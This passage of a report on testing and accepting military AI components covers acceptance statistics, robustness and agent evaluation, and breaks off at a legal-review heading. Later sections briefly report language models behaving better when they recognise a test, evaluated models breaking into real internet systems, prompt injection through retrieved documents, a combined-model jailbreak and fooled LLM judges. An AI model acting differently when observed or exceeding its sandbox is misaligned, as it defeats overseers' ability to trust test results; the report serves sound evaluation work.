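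| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 44% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 5 | 103 | 4.8% | 2% |

No finite test can bring both risks to zero, according to SARS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defence reliability manual. Someone therefore has to choose an acceptable level for each. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the office of the Pentagon's test director, sets no default for either risk and expects each programme to justify the levels it chooses. It also tells programmes to draw an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the system's true reliability. An accepting authority should ask for this curve, because it shows what the test could have detected. The producer's risk matters to the army as well as the supplier, because if the army rejects a good component, its analysts go on missing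 vehicles that the component would have found.

### The vehicle marker's result

The army's acceptance test of the vehicle marker contains 400 vehicles. The marker detects 374 of them, or 93.5%, so it passes the 90% criterion.

To allow for luck, a statistician calculates the lower 95% bound, which is the true detection rate at which a score of 374 or more would occur only 5% of the time. Here the bound is about 91%, so the result supports the claim that the component detects at least 90% of vehicles like those in the test.

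A bare pass would not have supported that claim, because the army's criterion applies to the measured rate rather than the true rate. A component with a true rate of exactly 90% would pass, with 360 or more detections out of 400, about half the time, and one with a true rate of 88% would pass about one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the army would need at least 371 detections out of 400. The vehicle marker also meets this higher threshold.

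The picture changes when the testers separate the results by conditions.

| Conditions | Vehicles | Detected | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 360 | 350 | 97.2% |
| Dust or dusk | 40 | 24 | 60.0% |
| All | 400 | 374 | 93.5% |

If half of the vehicles in real use appear in dust or at dusk, the expected detection rate is 0.5 × 97.2 + 0.5 × 60 = 78.6%. The rate falls below 90% if more than about 19% of vehicles appear in those conditions. The lower bound of 91% does not reflect this risk, because it accounts for chance variation in the sample but applies only if the mix of conditions in the field is the same as in the test.

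Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. If the component truly detected 90% of vehicles in dust or at dusk, it would find 24 or fewer out of 40 less than once in a million tests. But 40 vehicles give only a rough estimate, and the true detection rate in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. In clear daylight, the lower end of the plausible range is about 95%. The evidence would therefore support use in clear daylight much better than it supports the general claim that the component passed.

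### Why groups must be declared before the test

The army should look for weaknesses by dividing the results into groups after the test. But a group picked because its result was striking gives weaker evidence than a group named in the test plan.

Suppose a different component detects 93.5% of vehicles under all conditions, and an evaluator splits its 400 results into 20 groups of 20 by factors such as height, light and ground. Each group has only a small chance of doing badly by accident, but the chance that at least one shows a detection rate of 80% or less is about 53%. An evaluator who checks enough groups will probably find an apparent weakness that is due to chance.

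The supplier can exploit the same effect in reverse. After a failed test, it might propose leaving out flights above 1,200 metres, then those over pale sand, until the remaining vehicles give a rate above 90%. Each exclusion may sound reasonable, but if the supplier chose them by looking at the misses, the new rate is too high, and the army needs fresh trials to confirm the narrower claim.

Declaring groups in advance also gives the testers time to collect enough video for each. Forty vehicles are too few to demonstrate 90% with 95% confidence unless the component finds every one of them. A component that truly detects 95% in dust or at dusk would manage that only about 13% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of trials when testers want to limit both kinds of error:

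n ≥ (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, p is the failure rate the developers expect, and z₁ and z₂ come from a table of the normal distribution. If the limit is 10%, the expected rate is 5% and both risks are 5%, then z₁ and z₂ are 1.645 and n is about 290. The army would need that many vehicles in each group it wants to decide on separately, so it can test only a few groups. It should choose those where it expects a real difference or where misses would do the most harm. For the vehicle marker, dust and dusk were obvious candidates before the first flight.

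### Repeated attempts

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-trial test. If the supplier may try again with 29 new vehicles after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵, or about 21%. In ten tries it is about 38%. The system hasn't improved between tries, and the report on the successful one may be completely accurate.

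Retries are not always obvious. A supplier might train five models, test each and submit the best, or blame a failed run on a bad cable and start again. Machine learning developers routinely repeat training, and in DoD Manual 5000.101 the US Department of Defense allows them to repeat the training phase and its checks until the model reaches the required metrics. This is a sensible way to build a model, but the final score is weak evidence because the developers would have continued if it had been lower. A score on the manual's independent test data is stronger evidence.

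The army can allow for repeated attempts if it plans for them. If it allows five attempts of 44 trials each, and a pass requires no failures, a system that succeeds in 90% of trials has slightly less than a 5% chance of ever passing. In a sequential test, which lets testers stop early when the results are clear, the stopping rules also account for every look at the data. Neither method works if nobody knows how many attempts there were, so the authority should ask for a list of all runs, including any the testers abandoned.

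When the supplier has really repaired something between attempts, the new version should get a new test. The army shouldn't simply add the new results to the old version's. DOT&E similarly warns programmes against pooling data from different test events to calculate an average reliability.

### Trials that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, so that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in another more likely. Trials on vehicles in video often aren't independent. If a convoy of ten trucks drives through a dust cloud, the component may miss all ten for the same reason. Detecting one parked truck in 29 frames is close to a single success, even though a computer would count 29.

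Statisticians can estimate how much information remains. If the vehicles come in clips of m each, and ρ measures how similar the results within a clip are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective number of trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the army's 400 vehicles came from 40 clips showing ten each, and ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is then 400 / 3.7, or about 108. The measured rate is still 93.5%, but the lower 95% bound drops from about 91% to just under 90%, so the test no longer supports the claim. The authority therefore needs to know the number of separate flights, places and clips as well as the number of vehicles.

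Clustered failures are an old problem in software testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, cite earlier work in which failures clustered because a system's inputs drifted into a region that it handled badly and stayed there. An error can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely. Salako and Zhao's model supplements the usual failure probability with the probability that the system fails again when it has just failed.

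Salako and Zhao found that assuming that test results are independent is sometimes harmless but sometimes makes a reliability claim too optimistic. They also found that a run without any failures can give less confidence than a run with some. This can happen when successes come in long streaks, because a perfect run may be just one streak, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence that the results don't cluster.

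### Long tasks

An AI agent with a high success rate per step can have a much lower one for a whole task. If an agent needs twenty steps to plan a convoy's route, each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the plan, then the plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For a hundred steps, the figure is about 37%. If a supplier's advertised 99% accuracy is measured per step, the agent may therefore fail nearly one twenty-step task in five.

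For a twenty-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.74% of the time, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,170 steps without an error. Testing whole tasks instead takes 59 runs without a failure, or 1,180 steps. Testing steps separately therefore saves almost no testing, and it requires the assumption that the steps are independent. Whole-task tests don't need that assumption, because they include any runs in which an agent misreads the map at step two and repeats the mistake in every later step, or checks its own work and recovers.

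For equipment that runs continuously, hours take the place of steps. DOT&E gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, this is equivalent to an average of 62.5 hours between failures, because e^(−18/62.5) is 0.75. The conversion can also show that a requirement makes no sense. For a bomb carried by a fighter, a 99% chance of getting through a two-hour flight corresponds to an average of 199 hours between failures, but the bomb will never spend more than 50 hours in the air.

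### Failures too rare to test for

Testing on a few hundred well-chosen vehicles can establish whether the vehicle marker meets its modest criterion. For systems whose failure could kill many people, the required failure rates may be millions of times lower than the marker's. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't demonstrate such rates.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy of such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before it failed. If 10,000 copies ran side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

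The argument in Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, starts from a test without failures. For someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure. The same confidence in a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of testing.

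Finding and repairing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, so it doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini describe test data from a command and control system whose average time between failures grew from 289 to 1,054 units of running time as engineers fixed it. Total testing time grew from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period, so nearly twelve times as much testing brought less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

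Redundancy can't be assumed to solve this problem, because redundant versions of a program may fail together. Suppose three versions vote on each answer, and each is wrong once in a million inputs. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together about three times in a trillion inputs. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the level that matters, because shared failures would be too rare to observe. The objection probably applies at least as strongly to three vehicle detectors trained on the same video, since a truck under an unfamiliar kind of net could easily fool all three.

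The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely, because they are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could reach the aircraft target in about 1.3 years of testing, if testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. Computers have also become much faster. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation now makes very long tests feasible, but they thought this moved the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct. For the vehicle marker, people decide which answers are correct by marking the video. If they overlook the same netted trucks as the component, those misses will not be counted, however much more video of that kind is tested.

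They also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. British guidelines of the early 1990s treated one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate the nuclear industry could assume for safety-critical software. Showing that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. That many tests may be feasible for a shutdown system on a simulator, but would be very hard for a drone component that needs real, varied and correctly labelled video.

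Engineers still disagree about what to do when software needs to be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but concedes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Littlewood and Strigini make the more practical suggestion of designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. In a defence system, that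 could mean a simple mechanical interlock that prevents a dangerous action whatever the AI component does.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian statisticians reply that an assessor usually knows something about the system before the test. They express the assessor's beliefs as a probability, called the prior, and update it with the test results. This gives a probability that this particular system is good enough. Most people wrongly interpret the ordinary confidence figure as that probability.

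The prior can matter a great deal. Suppose half of the components that reach the army's 29-trial test are truly 98% reliable and the rest are 90% reliable. About 92% of those that pass will be the more reliable kind. If only one in ten of the components tested is the more reliable kind, the figure drops to about 57% for the same test result.

Few assessors can honestly state a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with that statement.

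For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to describe. The system either only just meets the developers' target, a failure rate of ε, or is only just worse than the required limit, b. If θ is the assessor's initial confidence in the target, the confidence after n successes that the system meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

In this example, the required limit is 1% and the target is 0.1%. The ordinary zero-failure rule requires 299 trials. The conservative Bayesian calculation gives the following numbers for a final confidence of 95%.

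| Initial confidence in the 0.1% target | Trials without failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore make most of the testing unnecessary, but an assessor with little initial confidence needs more trials than the ordinary rule requires. Salako and Zhao found that when the assessor also doubts that trials are independent, testing is futile below a certain level of initial confidence, because even favourable results eventually reduce confidence in the system.

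Defence testers already use Bayesian methods to save time. DOT&E compared two vehicle test plans, each with a consumer's risk of 10%. The classical plan, which allows one failure, needs 7,780 miles of driving and has a 58% chance of rejecting a good vehicle (the producer's risk). The Bayesian plan needs 2,940 miles and has a producer's risk of 5%. In a comparison of methods for IT systems published by the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA, 2025), Bayesian and sequential methods shortened tests by 40% to 60% while keeping both risks low.

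A Bayesian plan that saves test miles must replace them with trustworthy evidence from elsewhere. DOT&E therefore requires a programme to state in advance where the earlier data come from, under which conditions they are acceptable, how the testers scored failures and how they will combine the sources. Without such rules, an optimistic programme manager could enter a prior of 90% and skip most of the test.

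A supplier's record can provide the prior only if the new component resembles the earlier ones and those really met the 0.1% target. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or 86%, which would reduce the requirement in the example above from 299 trials to 128. But showing that even one of those five components met the target would have taken about 3,000 trials without a failure, or a long and well-documented period of use. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that claims for development methods usually had such evidence.

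Field records may also lack the necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. The paper finds that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data even when they try to use it cautiously. The army's log should therefore record whether the system missed a vehicle or drew a box around a shed.

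Results from an older version also need caution. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a reliability claim requires tests of the same version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. Retraining changes far more of a model than a typical repair does of a program. If the supplier retrains the vehicle marker, the 374 detections can at most contribute to the prior for the new model, and the supplier should have to explain why performance in clear daylight would carry over.

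## Why a pass does not establish general robustness

Even a sound statistical result describes only cases like those in the test. The army will fly its vehicle marker over villages and in lighting conditions that the test footage did not cover. Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those tested. A pass alone is weak evidence of robustness, though people often cite it as proof when defending such use.

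### The missing premise

Concluding from a pass that a system will perform elsewhere assumes that testers can use results at the test points to predict its behaviour between and beyond them. People rarely write this assumption down, and the test doesn't establish it. It usually comes from a theory of how the system works.

Suppose the vehicle marker detects 97% of vehicles at 900 metres and 93% at 1,200 metres, and ignore sampling error. If the army has good reason to believe that the detection rate never changes by more than r percentage points per 100 metres, the lowest possible rate between the two heights is:

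(R₁ + R₂ − r × d) / 2

Here R₁ and R₂ are the measured rates and d is the distance between the heights in hundreds of metres. If r is 2, the rate can't fall below (97 + 93 − 6) / 2 = 92%. If r is 20, it could fall to 65% with the same test results. With flights every 50 metres, the rate could drop by only about five points even with the larger r. But height is one of many factors, and the army can't sample all of them that finely.

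Engineers often know something like r for an airframe. As the US Department of Defense explains in its AI guidebook, the behaviour of a physical system generally changes smoothly and fairly slowly within its performance envelope, such as a range of altitudes, speeds and weather conditions. Engineers also tend to understand the exceptions. For example, they can predict from physics that an aircraft's behaviour may change abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, so a test team can concentrate its flights there and space the others more widely.

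US test officials doubt that anyone can do the same for machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that a system with very many possible states can be tested comprehensively only if someone can describe its performance envelope, which lets testers interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no underlying theory to support such inferences. According to the guidebook, in most cases nobody can predict where a learned model's equivalent of Mach 1 lies, and unacceptable performance may occur at scattered points throughout the range, not only at its edges. A crew could therefore encounter a failure even when operating well inside the limits.

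This problem is worse for individual images than for averages. The share of vehicles detected may decline smoothly with height even if the model stops detecting one truck when a shadow moves slightly. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. Conventional experimental designs may be adequate for the average, but finding the worst case requires a search in which each result guides the next test. For example, a tester could take a truck that the marker barely detects, then change the sun angle in a simulator step by step in whichever direction lowers the score.

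Formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling, can sometimes supply the missing premise. For example, they might prove that changing the pixels of a given image by less than a stated amount would not remove the box. The guidebook accepts that such methods can bound the worst-case errors of some trained models. But a camouflage net changes many pixels by a lot, and nobody has a formula that describes all possible images of netted trucks.

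Armed forces have a reason to demand a theory of how software works, even though they accept human analysts without a theory of the brain. They have long experience with people, who fail in familiar ways when they are tired or badly trained, so they can expect that an analyst who recognises trucks over grassland will probably recognise them in a town too. A force could build up similar experience with a family of models, since success in many different places makes success in the next one more likely, but a single pass provides very little of it.

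US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires test organisations to define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across the full space. The accepting authority should ask to see that rationale. An average score alone does not support a conclusion about performance across the full space.

### Four claims in one word

"Robust" may mean that a system tolerates ordinary variation, copes with new conditions, resists deliberate attack or behaves safely outside its operational design domain (ODD). These claims need different tests, and a system can satisfy one without the others. A vehicle marker that works in every kind of weather in its ODD might miss a truck with an odd pattern painted on its roof. A marker that detects nothing over snow might still be safe there if it warns the analyst that it can't work there.

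### Ordinary variation

Light, haze and terrain vary from flight to flight even within the ODD, so the evidence for this claim is a separate result for each important group of conditions.

An AI system's performance can fall sharply in bad weather. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. If the ODD includes such weather, Maven isn't robust even in the least demanding sense. To decide whether it is still useful, an authority would need the analysts' rate in the same weather, because people also see less through cloud.

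Weather also caused trouble in a US Air Force planning experiment in 2025. Vendors and Air Force programmers used AI to choose aircraft and weapons for given targets and to generate courses of action. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported that an algorithm needed 10 seconds for a plan that took a human 16 minutes. Some plans were unworkable, such as those that proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A speed test can't reveal this weakness, so evaluators would have to repeat the task in different weather and count the unworkable plans.

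### New conditions and the Air Force's 2021 test

Some conditions will be absent from both the training data and the test. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, states that models in service are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways.

Testers can't try every new condition, but they can measure how well a model performs in some. The supplier could train one version of the vehicle marker without any video of towns and test it on video of towns, then do the same with separate versions for desert and grassland. Good results in all three trials would be evidence that the training method produces models that work on unfamiliar terrain, but they would be little evidence of how well those models work with an unfamiliar camera.

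A much-repeated example of failure in new conditions comes from Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, who described a test of an experimental target recogniser in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

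The sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed, although Defense One called the change a "subtle tweak". The case is therefore evidence of poor performance under substantially new conditions, not of extreme sensitivity to a small change in view. The result also does not show which change caused the poor performance. Testers could have separated the effects by choosing two values for each of the three factors and testing all eight combinations.

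The numbers also call for some caution because they come from a general's spoken remarks. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reported the story that month, and Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test. The 90% could mean that the program was confident about nine cases in ten, or that its average confidence was 90%. On either reading, anyone relying on its confidence would have had little warning that it was usually wrong.

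Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, similarly said that a model becomes brittle when its data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle.

### Deliberate attack

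An attacker searches for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose one in a million possible paint patterns would hide a truck from the vehicle marker. A test of 1,000 random patterns has about a 0.1% chance of including one of these. An enemy with a copy of the model could try millions of patterns on a computer until one worked, then paint it on every truck.

A test of resistance therefore needs people who try to defeat the system. In DoD Manual 5000.101, the US Department of Defense requires survivability and lethality testing to include four types of attack: poisoning the data, deceiving the system with misleading inputs, questioning it to obtain information, and extracting information from it. The test report should record how much the attackers knew about the model, how long they worked and how often they could try an input. If a team without access to the model fails to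 defeat the system in two weeks, that is weak evidence that the system would resist an enemy who has captured a laptop with the model on it.

Attackers should also test the complete system. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker used two language models that both appeared safe. Each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining them. An attacker can combine models by giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job to the more capable one and the openly harmful parts to the other. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it undermines any argument that a system must resist attack because each of its models does.

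### Safe behaviour outside the ODD

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires safe behaviour outside the ODD but lets the project decide what form it takes (paragraphs 171 and 209). The vehicle marker could "fail safe" by removing its boxes and displaying a warning, or "fail operational" by keeping the boxes and telling the analyst to search the whole frame.

The army can test this by playing video from beyond each boundary and counting the warnings. If the system warns on all of 59 independent clips, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it would warn on at least 95% of clips of that kind. The army should also count false warnings inside the ODD, because analysts soon ignore a warning that appears on every flight.

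Some boundaries are easier to warn about than others. An altimeter can detect that the drone is too high. Recognising snow probably takes another learned model, which may fail on an unfamiliar kind of snow. The 2021 case suggests that the marker's own confidence score would be a poor substitute. If the Air Force's program reported high confidence in 90% of cases and was right in only 25%, at least 65% of its answers were both high-confidence and wrong, and a rule that hid low-confidence answers would have let all of those through.

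### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Unlike the vehicle marker, an AI agent may change between the test and its first use. Richard and colleagues examined how this affects established testing methods in military command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. These covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and human-machine teaming, and three stages: testing components, testing the integrated system and monitoring it in service. They also interviewed a dozen experts.

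The researchers asked what each practice assumes about the test article. They kept an assumption only if a method's description stated or directly implied it. Eight assumptions remained, and the researchers argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | It devises sequences of actions that nobody listed |
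| Specifiable inputs | They know in advance what kinds of input the system will receive | It chooses its own sources as it works |
| Fixed connections | The system uses the same tools and platforms in service | It may gain tools or further agents after the test |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
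| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without any declared change |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same throughout | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification fixes |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | It works fast, delegates tasks and changes its behaviour |

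One of their scenarios shows how sampling from classes of actions can miss a dangerous one. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. The first transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the main force's screening unit an hour before the force goes into action. A conventional test plan might class both as "unit reassignment" and test only the harmless one.

Unpredictable inputs cause two further problems. A document the agent retrieves may contain hidden instructions, which the model may follow even though the document passes every format check. The agent may also consult different sources in different test conditions. If it does worse in a bad-weather test, the testers may be unable to tell whether the weather or the change of sources was the cause.

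Changes of objective are difficult to judge from an agent's output. An agent that moves fuel deliveries up its list may have read new intelligence correctly or misunderstood the commander, and the new list would look the same in both cases. When several agents work together, it is hard even to measure an effect. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

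The paper's central argument is that even if the test data are accurate and the claim is clear, the reasoning that connects them no longer holds. This is a harder version of the missing-premise problem. The army can't be sure how the vehicle marker, a fixed model, will respond to new conditions, and with an agent it also can't be sure that the system in service is the one it tested.

### Memory that changes behaviour

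Retained memory is the clearest case. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps an up-to-date picture of ship movements for a naval task group, which each new watch officer inherits. The agent stores its own inferences alongside the sensor reports and doesn't distinguish between them. If it wrongly infers on Monday that a contact is a fishing boat, it may treat this as fact on Thursday.

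The model's weights and version number haven't changed in those three days, so configuration control still lists it as the system that passed. Because nobody has declared a change, no rule requires a new test. The navy could keep the tested configuration by freezing the agent's memory, but it would lose the continuity between watches that it wanted the agent to provide.

Testers can measure the effect of memory by changing it and holding everything else constant. They could give a convoy-planning agent the same task with an empty memory and with a memory from a month of service. The agent's plans vary from run to run, so each condition needs many runs. If the agent produced a workable route in 46 of 50 runs with an empty memory but only 33 of 50 with the month-old one, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Richard and colleagues cite research that used a memory-free comparison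 to trace an agent's behavioural tendencies to its accumulated memory. However, the comparison covers only the memories that the testers tried, and the agent's memory will be different after another month of service.

### Narrower claims that survive

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims for which it might be possible to gather evidence, and highlight four kinds of claim that could hold up if the methods mature.

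A force might show that an agent is dependable in a tightly defined role. Testers can sample the situations covered by "proposes routes for supply convoys on mapped roads, for a logistics officer to approve", but "supports operational planning" is too open to sample in this way. The approach borrows from the operational design domain (ODD) and, as the researchers acknowledge, has the same difficulties in war.

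The force might also show that evaluators can recognise a bad plan from the steps that produced it, even if the final answer looks acceptable. For example, an agent could propose a good route after consulting an out-of-date bridge survey that happened not to matter this time. Because agents leave long records, developers often use another language model to judge them. Such judges can change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions without changing the meaning. In a 2026 study that Richard and colleagues cite, altering an agent's recorded reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. The researchers consider these judges better suited to exploration and sorting cases than to certification.

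Enforced limits on actions probably offer the strongest support. A separate program can check each proposed action before it takes effect and block any order that lacks an officer's approval. The army then has to show only that the checking program works and that the agent can't bypass it, without having to predict what the agent will propose. This works only for rules that someone can write precisely, so a program can't check in the same way whether a plan "respects the commander's intent".

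A force can measure how much an agent's results vary by repeating a task with the same model, tools and starting memory and recording the outcomes. The authority then knows how often to expect a poor plan, although no single run becomes more predictable. Later testers can also use the results as a baseline for deciding whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on the eight assumptions from the properties of agents and published descriptions of methods. They ran no experiments, so the paper doesn't measure how badly existing tests mislead, and classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Many of the proposed remedies exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The researchers didn't assess human supervision as a remedy, because evidence about it would require studies of operators. Their work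 is a good reason to demand a better argument from anyone who wants to field an agent, but it doesn't prove that a particular agent will fail.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers have found that some large language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. These models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, and in some experiments they broke rules less often when they did so. In some cases, misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed this recognition. The size of the effect varies between models and tests, and a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

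Mistaking a real environment for a simulated one can also be dangerous. Richard and colleagues cite failures in evaluation programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In Anthropic's case, the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

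This matters most for claims about a model's decisions, such as whether an agent respects a limit on its authority. It matters less for the vehicle marker's detection rate, because an image detector has no comparable understanding of its situation. For an agent, testers can make scenarios more realistic, vary the cues that might reveal the test and compare test behaviour with records from supervised use. If the agent requests approval in every test but skips it in one exercise in ten, the exercises are the better guide to its behaviour. Enforced limits also help, because the checking program blocks an unauthorised order whatever the model infers about its situation.

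### Rewording a robustness claim

An acceptance decision should make separate statements about ordinary variation, new conditions, attack and behaviour outside the operational design domain (ODD), instead of saying "the vehicle marker is robust". Each statement needs its own result, and any statement about untested conditions needs a reason to believe it.

For ordinary variation in conditions, the army can state that the recorded configuration detected 350 of 360 vehicles in clear daylight but only 24 of 40 in dust or at dusk. It might add that it expects similar daylight results at untested heights between 300 and 1,500 metres, because detection declined gradually across the tested heights and the software processes images the same way at every height in that range. An engineer can challenge that reasoning, which would not be possible if the army simply called the system "robust".

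Suppose the army has also tested the marker against attack and beyond its height limit. The army could state that a team without access to the model tried 20 paint patterns in two weeks and hid a truck with three of them. It could add that the marker displayed a warning in all 59 clips from above 1,500 metres. For new conditions, it might have to state that nobody has tested the marker over snow or with another camera, and that it makes no claim about either.

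A claim about an agent needs a few more details. "The planning agent is reliable" could become "starting with an empty memory, the agent proposed a workable route in 46 of 50 runs on mapped roads, and a separate program blocked every order that lacked an officer's approval". If the unit plans to keep the agent's memory from day to day, the claim must also state that the agent proposed a workable route in only 33 of 50 runs with a month of memory.

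## What test results can and cannot say about legality

A precise performance claim does not settle whether the law allows the army to use the system. The question hardly arises while the vehicle marker only draws boxes for an analyst. But suppose the army wants to connect it to a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target. The operator would launch the munition, and the marker would then select a vehicle for it to strike without human approval. The supplier has retrained the model for this purpose and reports that it identifies military vehicles correctly 95% of the time.

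### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to conduct weapons reviews. When such a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty begins with study, a lawyer can object to a requirement before the army has paid for a prototype. The duty also covers weapons that a state buys abroad. The seller's review can inform the buyer's, but the two states may have joined different treaties, so the buyer has to reach its own conclusion.

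More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Russia and China, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains the same duty to review weapons. It contains many of the rules that reviewers apply, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and a state can hardly be sure it is obeying those rules without examining its weapons. The United States has required legal reviews as national policy since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. Only a minority of the protocol's parties have made a standing review procedure public, and no rule requires them to publish their findings.

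Legal reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. A memorandum that the US Secretary of War signed in September 2026 sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The 10 days begin only when the reviewer has received the necessary information, so a test team that assembles the legal evidence during the trials can save more time than a faster review would.

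### The weapon and the attack

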